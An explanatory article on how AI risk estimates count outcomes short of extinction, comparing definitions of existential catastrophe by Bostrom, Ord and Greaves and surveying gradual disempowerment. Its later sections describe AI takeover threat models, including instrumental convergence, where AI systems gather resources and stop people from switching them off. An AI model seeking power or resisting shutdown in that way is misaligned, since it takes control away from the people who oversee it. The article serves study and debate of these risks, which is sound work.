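# How non-extinction catastrophes are counted in AI risk estimates and priorities

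## Extinction and other permanent losses: the basic ideas

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Extinction is the clearest case. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) also consider outcomes that people survive, such as AI systems taking power and keeping it, a dictatorship using AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, or civilisation permanently ceasing to develop. Some published estimates of AI risk include these outcomes, others leave them out, and many come with no definition.

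Two people can both put the risk from AI at 10% and mean different events. One may mean the death of every human within ten years, while the other may mean any future, however distant, in which humans no longer decide what happens to them.

The public argument about AI in September 2026 centered on figures of this kind. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). He wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes both that figure and one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The numbers don't show which of the two is more pessimistic, because Hubinger named an event and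 a deadline and Amodei's phrase contains neither. One person could hold both estimates without contradiction, since everyone dying would count as things going badly.

A figure's meaning can also change as people repeat it. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's ten-year forecast correctly but a few lines later restated it as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, a period less than half as long.

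Such a number is informally called p(doom), a person's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, often with the outcome left undefined. Shendruk takes doom to mean only human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) found no single meaning. Some people it describes mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Even people who agree on extinction may be answering different questions. The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists, among others, death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, can truthfully report 20% with that last condition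 or 10% without it.

"Existential risk", or x-risk, is an older term with a published definition, but people also use it loosely. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), by a mathematician new to the subject, defines x-risk at the outset as extinction by AI and nothing wider. The AI researcher Samuel Marks wrote more broadly of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) asks with some exasperation what could be similarly bad to human extinction. The question is fair, and philosophers have had at least the outline of an answer since 2002.

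### Why permanence is the dividing line

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He did not spell out what "potential" means, but it can be read as the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants.

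A terminal outcome in this scheme can leave people alive. Bostrom's examples at the personal and local scales include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. Whether a worldwide disaster is terminal depends on whether it ends. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover from them, though both would be extremely horrible. If the same Reich lasted for ever, it would be a candidate for existential catastrophe, even if no single year of it were any worse. *Existential catastrophe*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses the same test. It counts a collapse of civilisation as existential only if the collapse is both global and irreversible, and classes a global collapse that people can reverse as a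 global catastrophe.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible. Forecasters need something they can check, so they often use a death toll instead, such as more than 10% of people dying within five years. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a recent project of this type, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the damage AI will do. The scale runs up to the loss of 10% of the world's population. The AI systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

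The AI forecasters put the chance of a disaster that kills at least 10% of people below 5% by 2050, while Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% by about 2036. These forecasts contradict each other even with the definitions fixed. Any event that kills everyone also kills 10% of everyone, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely as extinction over the same period, yet the forecasters give it a lower probability over a longer period. Neither forecast covers a future in which AI takes control and nobody dies.

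The usual argument for treating permanent losses separately, even though a recoverable disaster could kill billions, goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and extinction would prevent all the human history that could fill them. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates the size of that loss. A population of one billion living on Earth for a billion years would make 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length.

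Parfit was writing about extinction, but his reasoning does not depend on anyone dying. If the surviving 1% could never rebuild, most of that history would be lost as well. The more familiar way of counting leaves out survivable outcomes. Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of the people now alive. An AI takeover that kills nobody adds nothing to such a total, however long it lasts.

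### The definitions and Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom revised the definition in the 2013 paper to cover two kinds of threat to intelligent life that began on Earth. One is its "premature extinction", and the other is a drastic and permanent loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Adding "premature" excluded cases in which humanity dies out after achieving what it could. Adding "desirable" made explicit that the loss is of good futures, which means that somebody has to judge which futures are good.

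The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the terms from the research group Convergence Analysis, gives this definition alongside two longer ones from Bostrom. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explains losing potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which he divides into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form. He deliberately does not specify how much potential must be lost, except that very little can remain. Setting this threshold is itself a problem, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival ways of stating what has been lost.

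Convergence Analysis also points out that a disaster can meet Ord's wording without anything looking like a catastrophe at the time. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may have locked in a bad future. Ord dates a slow disaster by its point of no return, so a probability "within 100 years" can include harm that arrives much later. A forecaster who dates disasters by when people die would put the same disaster in a different century, or miss it.

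An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but writers often use the first phrase to mean the second. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on pandemics whose model assigns each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". The phrase presumably refers to the catastrophe itself, since read literally it describes a chance of causing a chance.

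In the 2013 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, his term for economic productivity and control over nature near the feasible maximum. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because progress levels off or civilisation collapses. Flawed realization means that humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so only a small part of the possible value ever comes about. Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later events permanently ruin them.

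Most earlier discussion concerned only extinction. Bostrom grouped the other three with it because they too would blight all, or almost all, future generations, and so were of "comparable seriousness". The argument relies on expected value, the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the future could be astronomically long, even a modest but permanent inefficiency adds up to a huge loss, and a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible loses nearly as much value as extinction would.

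Bostrom lists the assumptions behind that conclusion, which are that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Without those assumptions, "comparable" is much harder to defend. A reader who cares chiefly about people alive today will not easily accept that a comfortable life under permanent AI rule is a loss comparable to being killed. Bostrom thinks other ethical outlooks also give reasons to avoid existential catastrophe, though perhaps not with the same priority.

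Bostrom notes that extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. This difference affects estimates of their probability. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines with no conscious experience replace biological intelligence. That future might be rich and technically advanced, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Two forecasters could agree about every physical fact of such a future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

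Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, because he sees no reason to think a biological category matches what people have reason to value. If humans changed themselves so much that they no longer met the biological criteria for being human, he thinks this would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Convergence Analysis similarly does not count it as extinction if humans are replaced by descendants they would be happy to be replaced by. Survey respondents asked about "human extinction" without a definition may well not make that exception.

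### Seven test outcomes

Writers on AI have their own vocabulary for non-extinction outcomes, and it cuts across Bostrom's classes. An AI takeover happens when AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power, whether or not people die. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to influence their own future; it is gradual when it comes through growing dependence on AI and not through a seizure of power. In value lock-in, a set of values, rules or rulers becomes so entrenched that it persists indefinitely. Stagnation means that civilisation survives but permanently stops developing, far below what it could reach. (Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation is wider, since it also takes in collapse without recovery.)

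These categories overlap. A takeover disempowers people, and a locked-in regime might cause stagnation by blocking new technology, a case Bostrom mentions. Adding separate probabilities for takeover, disempowerment and lock-in therefore counts some futures twice.

Definitions are easier to compare by which outcomes they include than by their wording. They differ on most of the seven outcomes below.

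1. AI kills everyone.
2. AI seizes control, and people live on comfortably with no say in the future.
3. Control passes to AI gradually, through economic and political dependence. At no point does any system seize power.
4. A small human group uses AI to rule permanently. Bostrom sketched one route to this in 2002: a few people control the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and choose its goals.
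5. Civilisation stays near today's level for good. Nothing need break down; Ord's example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress.
6. Civilisation collapses and never recovers, perhaps because earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach.
7. Humans deliberately hand the future to AI successors that keep their values.

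## What counts as losing most of humanity's potential

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This clearly includes extinction, but it doesn't settle whether a dictatorship that will probably, but not certainly, last forever would count. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers the possible definitions one at a time, starting with extinction and moving on to losses that people survive.

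### Repairing the extinction definition

The narrowest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Like Bostrom, Greaves revises it to count only early extinction and to give the species itself no special importance. She also takes sentience into account. She thinks that, from an impartial point of view, replacement by AI need not be a disaster as long as the AIs share the two traits that make humans special, intelligence and a high capacity for well-being.

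Location doesn't matter either. If the Earth became uninhabitable while people's descendants thrived on other planets, that should not count as an existential catastrophe. But if everyone descended from life on Earth died, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation wouldn't make up for it. Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Under the repaired definition, it is not an existential catastrophe if a sentient AI kills every human and takes their place, because intelligent and sentient life that began on Earth still exists. Greaves adds in a footnote that even replacement by an AI that feels nothing need not be a catastrophe, provided the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Many people would reject both conclusions. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that whether people ought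 to prevent human extinction often depends on what they take humanity to mean, and so on what they value about humans.

Vasco Grilo, in a 2024 commentary on Greaves, applies the same reasoning to natural disasters. If an asteroid killed every human, another intelligent species might evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average and that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%, so an asteroid that wiped out humanity would almost never be an existential catastrophe. Grilo gets the 132 million years by doubling the time since the last mass extinction, but one case is very weak evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence. He makes an exception for extinction by a hostile AI, because the AI would probably keep control of the future even if another intelligent species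 evolved.

Greaves's main complaint is that the repaired definition still omits disasters that people survive. One of her examples is a war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level for good. Another is climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people, without humanity dying out any sooner.

A definition that counts only extinction can give a catastrophe the wrong date, even when extinction follows. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime whose mass surveillance makes escape impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. By that definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. They think the worst of the damage came when the regime took hold, because extinction was then only a matter of time.

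### Extinction as a yardstick

Greaves includes survivable disasters by using extinction as a benchmark. She counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anybody dies. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition depends only on differences in value, so nobody has to decide which futures are worth exactly zero. If extinction is set at 0 and the expected future at 100, an event that leaves a future worth 5 destroys 95% of the expected value.

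Greaves's comparison with extinction only works if extinction would be enormously bad, and some people think it wouldn't be. On some "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, it isn't clear how bad it is that future generations never exist. Other people give so much priority to preventing suffering that an empty world may not seem worse to them than a populated one. Still others think humans do so much harm to animals that an early end to humanity would be an improvement. Greaves observes that all of these people might still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as a disaster of the largest kind. They would then need a way to define such disasters that doesn't depend on extinction being very bad.

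This test gives the wrong results for people who think extinction would be only slightly bad, or even good. If extinction would destroy only 1 unit of value, an event that destroys 0.95 units counts as "existential" because it is nearly as bad as extinction, even though the loss is minor. If extinction would be an improvement, the threshold for loss falls below zero, so an event that changes nothing qualifies. Greaves leaves open what these people should use instead, though for someone worried about animals she suggests measuring only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent. In the rest of her paper, she assumes that extinction would be enormously bad.

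### Judging afterwards

Greaves's first wider definition of existential catastrophe covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where value means the value of what actually happens. Suppose a regime uses AI to take over the world and looks very likely to last forever. People living under it couldn't be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might fall after forty years and the future might then go well. In that case, the takeover wouldn't count as one, even though those forty years were terrible.

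People can still talk about the risk in advance. If such takeovers usually turn out to be permanent, anything that makes one less likely reduces existential risk. Greaves calls the definition reasonable, though it differs from the published ones.

Greaves worries that the definition is too broad. Helping a stranger across the road very slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. In principle, this could lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later, and the definition would then count the act of helping as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not fatal to the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and not helping was just as likely to lead to disaster, so counting the act as a catastrophe gives no one a reason to stop helping people across roads.

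One way to exclude the road-crossing is to count only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths are part of a tsunami. This would also exclude nearly everything else, because most of the loss from a permanent dictatorship or from extinction is spread over the centuries that follow. Another way is to count only losses that somebody could have predicted, but Greaves thinks it is then simpler to judge events in advance.

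### Judging in advance

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They were thinking of a regime that takes over and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle that case, because it requires the destruction of potential to be permanent. If humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent, but it still seems wrong to say that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, since it is exactly the kind of thing people should try to avoid.

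Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 just before the takeover, and extinction has a value of 0. The regime has a 70% chance of being permanent, which would make the future worthless, and a 30% chance of falling, after which people recover the full 100. Once the regime is in power, the expected value of the future is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30. The takeover therefore reduces expected value by 70% on the day it happens, even if a revolution overthrows the regime forty years later.

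This takeover is an existential catastrophe if the term means losing at least half of expected value, but not if it means losing at least 90%. Suppose a forecaster gives such a takeover a 10% chance of happening this century. If the takeover is judged in advance, the probability of an existential catastrophe from this source is 10% with the lower threshold and zero with the higher one. If it is judged afterwards, the probability is 10% × 70%, or 7%. The forecaster's beliefs about the world are the same in all three cases.

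Under this definition, a single history can contain several existential catastrophes, which is one of the odd consequences that Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept. Suppose a takeover leaves a 10% chance of escape, so that expected value falls from 100 to 10. If the regime eliminates that chance some years later, expected value falls from 10 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe because it destroys the expected value that was left.

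If people escape instead, expected value rises from 10 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been another example. A history in which people escape contains both an existential catastrophe and a good future, so an existential catastrophe can be more likely than a ruined future. Many people who give a figure for AI risk presumably mean the probability of a ruined future.

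Expectations also affect what counts as a loss. Greaves points out that an event that was nearly certain hardly changes expected value when it happens. Suppose an AI takeover would leave people living comfortably in a future worth 20, while the future without a takeover would be worth 100. Someone who gave the takeover a 10% chance expected a future worth 92, so when it happens their expected value falls by 78%. Someone who gave it a 95% chance expected only 24, so theirs falls by 17%. If the threshold is a 50% loss, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by the first person's probabilities but not by the second's.

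### Whose probabilities?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, meaning roughly how likely something is given the evidence a person has.

Greaves starts from the evidence at some moment, supposes that the event happens, and works out how good the future would then be. With evidential probabilities, looking for a sudden drop in people's actual expectations would miss some cases. Extinction leaves nobody whose expectations could drop, and people under a permanent dictatorship might reasonably go on hoping because they have no evidence that it is permanent.

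Greaves distinguishes two ways of supposing this with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and AI makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows. Everyone else thinks the regime will probably fall. Say they give it a 20% chance of being permanent, so that the expected value of the future is 80, and then learn that it is permanent.

The first way is conditioning, the ordinary method of updating on new information. Given the discovery, the regime is almost certainly permanent, so expected value falls from 80 to about 0 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong to Greaves, since the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over and people only learned of it through the discovery. Greaves prefers the second way, counterfactual imaging, which considers only what the event would bring about. Finding out that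 a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so expected value stays at 80 and the discovery doesn't count as a catastrophe.

A catastrophe that everyone already knows about is also hard to classify. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and people have known about it since, their probabilities in 2023 already take it into account. Supposing that it happened doesn't change them, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe relative to 2023. One answer is to use the evidence people had before the takeover.

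Objective chances avoid some of this, because a regime can be almost certain to last whether or not anyone knows it. But if the laws of physics determine everything in advance, the chance of whatever happens was always 1, and no event ever changes it. Greaves therefore considers chances at a coarser level of description, where a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics determines each toss. John F. Kennedy was describing this kind of chance when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But the same event might have a different chance at the level of psychology, biology or political science, and it isn't obvious which level to use.

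### Whether "potential" means anything different

Most writers on existential risk, Bostrom and Ord included, speak of lost potential, not lost expected value. Greaves tries three meanings for the word.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly anything reduces it, because almost no future ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so potential by this definition is intact, but the takeover has made that future extremely unlikely. Greaves thinks the takeover should clearly count as an existential catastrophe.

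Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity took the best available course from now on. This definition excludes many of the cases that worry people. A permanent human dictatorship is a catastrophe because the rulers won't take the best course, but it might not destroy humanity's potential in this sense, since that course may still be available to them. An AI takeover that no human effort could reverse would still count.

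The remaining meaning accounts for how likely the various futures are, and Greaves argues that this makes potential the same as expected value. She recommends dropping the word "potential" from the official definition. Treating potential as expected value removes a distinction that some writers want to keep. Convergence Analysis does not count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well, but in terms of expected value, being certain never to use an opportunity is as bad as not having it.

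Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, also notes the reliance on probabilities but draws a more sceptical conclusion. Arepo argues that if "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is unlikely, there is no natural line between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. On some assumptions the chance of a very good future is already low, so humanity may be in an "unrecoverable" state today. Arepo would rather drop the category and estimate how much each event changes the chance of a very good future.

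Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes a large and permanent drop in humanity's expected value. She includes "permanent" to exclude a case she admits is unrealistic, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and everything returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss is as large as the loss from extinction, but it ends, whereas the disasters people actually worry about make every later century worse. "Permanent" has to mean that the loss could be expected to last, judging by what people could know at the time. If the loss had to last in fact, the definition would depend on hindsight.

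Adding that word also makes the definition a little more descriptive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition, one without value judgements, might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage such judgements. Greaves is not convinced. Under such a definition, people with different values would agree on which events qualify but disagree about how bad they are. At present they disagree about which events qualify, and she doesn't think either situation is clearly better for discussion. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp go further and propose separating the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of human existence. They argue that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions, and that these assumptions affect which risks researchers prioritise. Their proposal would appeal to forecasters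 because two people can check whether a government has fallen without agreeing on what makes a future good.

### How much has to go

None of this settles what "a large fraction" is. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable, and she thinks some vagueness is right because the concept is vague. Ord writes, in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". If 55% were lost, the greater part would be gone, but the remaining 45% would hardly be "very little". In Forethought's *Better Futures*, an essay series on improving the long-term future, the philosopher William MacAskill uses "existential catastrophe" to mean a near-total loss of value. At the other extreme, one person who surveyed AI researchers thought that losing 10% was enough.

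The threshold hardly matters if every likely future is either excellent or almost worthless, because any threshold from 10% to 90% then separates the same two groups. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when futures divide this way. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that futures probably don't. A permanent dictator might want almost anything, from the best possible society to the worst. Rival groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others wasting it. If half the resources went to groups that wasted them, the future would lose about half its potential value, which counts as a catastrophe under Greaves's lower threshold but not under her higher one.

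MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which what people should do depends on the threshold. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently entrench some authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% worse. The expected value of the future is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Somebody who tries only to minimise existential risk will still choose the world government, because the loss of just over 4% is below all the usual thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 4% would make the world government itself a certain existential catastrophe.

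One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of the same argument, disputed that middling losses are common. The reader replied that most things that could permanently keep humanity from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value. They would then count as existential catastrophes under almost any threshold. The reader allowed that an even division of the universe would be an exception. This disagreement is about which futures are likely, so changing the definition won't resolve it.

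The percentage of potential lost also depends on the baseline. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom as comparing the future with the most optimistic potential humanity could reach, whereas their own definition compares it with what people could expect. If the best feasible future is worth 1,000, the expected future 100, and the actual future 80, the loss is 92% against the best but only 20% against expectations. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a world radically better than today's, with real joy and freedom, that might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible. Arepo objects that people who lived happily on Earth until the sun died, but never spread into space, would count as having suffered an existential catastrophe without anyone noticing. Readers who see "10% risk of existential catastrophe" are unlikely to have that future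 in mind.

### The seven outcomes

The table applies four of the definitions to the test outcomes. It takes "a large fraction" to mean most of the value.

| Outcome | Premature extinction, as repaired by Greaves | Value lost, judged afterwards | Expected value lost, judged in advance | Potential destroyed (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI kills everyone | Yes, unless the AI is sentient | Yes, unless the AI creates comparable value | Yes, unless people could expect it to | Yes |
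| 2. AI rules, people live comfortably | No | Depends on what the AI does with the future | Depends on what it will probably do | Yes, if very little potential remains |
| 3. Control passes to AI gradually | No | As for 2 | As for 2, if the whole process is one event | As for 2, from the point of no return |
| 4. A small group rules permanently | No | Yes, if most value goes | Yes, if permanent rule was likely and would cost most value | Yes, if the regime is terrible |
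| 5. Civilisation stays near today's level | Not until people die out early | Yes, if the future could have been far better | Yes, if people could expect far better | Yes, if potential greatly exceeds today's level |
| 6. Collapse without recovery | Not until the survivors die out | Yes | Yes, if recovery was unlikely | Yes |
| 7. Deliberate handover to AI successors | No, if they are sentient | No, if they do well | No, if people could expect them to | No, if they keep humanity's potential |

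The "no" entries for stagnation and collapse in the extinction column are less certain than they look. Arepo argues that such states are bad mainly because they keep humanity on Earth, where it will die out much sooner than if it had spread through space. On this view they do lead to extinction, but perhaps hundreds of millions of years after the event that made it unavoidable, so no forecast that ends in 2100 would include it.

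Gradual loss of control is hard to classify for a different reason. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event, as do Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but growing dependence on AI might consist of many small steps. If each of a hundred steps removes 2% of the remaining value, about 13% is left at the end. Each step falls far below a 50% threshold, although together they remove 87% of the original value. If slow catastrophes qualify, as Convergence Analysis thinks they should, the hundred steps have to be counted as a single event.

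## Humans losing control to AI without dying out

People could lose control of their future in small steps. AI systems could also seize control, or people could hand it over on purpose.

A seizure of control requires AI systems with aims that people don't share. The usual reason for expecting one is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* relies on this idea. Its author told a critic who found the word "disempowerment" unclear that it mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. By that usage, people living comfortably under AI rule don't count as disempowered.

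People could also lose influence without any AI trying to take it. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, people could lose power, and might die out, even if developers succeed in preventing AI from seeking power. In a deliberate handover, by contrast, people choose to give AI the authority to govern.

Real cases might combine voluntary handover with seizure. A government that already depends on AI for its army and food supply may agree to hand over its remaining powers because it has no practical alternative. An AI with hostile aims would have less left to seize if it already ran the banks and the power grid.

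### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed human labour and thought to function. If AI can supply that labour and thought, the systems can thrive without serving people.

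Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages, which is why much of the economy produces what ordinary people want. If AI does the same work better for less money, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that uses AI instead. As wages disappear, most people lose their say in what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even if they get richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people receive 60 of the 100 units of income in an economy. If the economy grows to 10,000 units while their share falls to 1%, they receive 100 units. They are two-thirds richer but have gone from controlling most spending to controlling almost none. They could later become poor if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

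Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on them to obey. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI systems do the policing, the government has less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content, and citizens can no longer pressure it by refusing to cooperate.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil rather than on their citizens' work. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. The paper says most people in such states live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich by world standards. Their governments have provided subsidies and public jobs while allowing citizens little say, so these two countries are a better model for people living comfortably without influence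 than for mass poverty.

Culture also depends on people because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. Ideas that harmed their followers badly enough therefore tended to disappear along with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. Once AI systems produce and pass on most culture, ideas that are bad for people could flourish anyway. AI companions could also replace some of the relationships through which people now pass on their values.

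Some of this could happen before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects values their human members wouldn't have chosen on their own. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still held the jobs.

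Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human control in different systems to reinforce one another. This would make it harder to use one system to protect another, for instance by voting for laws that keep humans in work. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. More favorable laws and public opinion then allow them to replace more workers, and a government that depends on their taxes has little reason to object.

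It is hard to say when people in this story lose control. It could be when wages fall below half of national income, when an election changes a policy for the last time, or when a country can no longer switch off its AI systems without running short of food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical ability to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. Control depends on whether people could take the work back in practice, which they may not find out until they try.

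The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while people were still better than AI at some essential jobs, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

### Would people notice and stop it?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Tom Davidson objects that people don't need wages if they own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may drive those wages down to the bare cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson agrees that most people could lose nearly all their economic power, because few own much capital, but he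 expects the power to go to a small number of humans. That would be closer to the fourth test outcome, permanent rule by a small group, than to the third.

Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, though, and somebody who loses their investments in a fully automated economy can't go back to work. Money can also be collected in a person's name without that person controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much to collect or how to spend it. The comparison is imperfect because English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament had Charles I beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

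Davidson also expects powerful people to get good advice. If developers can make AI truthful and loyal to its users, presidents and company heads can ask it whether their decisions will make them lose power. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so they might be able to coordinate. Ordinary voters could have AI representatives to look after their political interests, and shareholders could vote against any arrangement that threatened their control.

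Advice to keep humans in charge of AI is less useful to a group that can't safely follow it. For example, one group might tell its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while a rival adds the condition that humans must stay in charge. If this condition slows the rival down and the first group destroys it, the survivors will be people who are no longer in charge. This assumes that only one group can survive. If both can, the cautious group loses some of what it had but keeps control of the rest. How much competition disadvantages cautious groups is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides of this debate.

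Relying on an AI adviser may also weaken a person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures disempowerment as what a person could have achieved alone at the start minus what they can expect to achieve after relying on an AI, judged by their original goals. If the two figures are 60 and 50, disempowerment is 10. In this model, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less by ignoring it. A benevolent adviser might still raise the second figure to 80. The measure would then be −20, an improvement, even though the person had become less able to manage alone. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants.

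A slow problem gives governments time to respond. Davidson thinks people will understand gradual disempowerment better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them, so work on faster threats is more urgent. Subramanyam Sahoo is less hopeful, and in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep rescuing visibly collapsing sectors but ignore the slow decline of people's economic role. Democratic procedures survive in this scenario, but people no longer understand the AI decisions that come before them. Climate change is a partial precedent, since decades of scientific warnings have produced a slow and insufficient response.

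*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough that mistakes can still be corrected, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. If institutions are already worse than that, AI has less to damage, but people are also less able to defend themselves.

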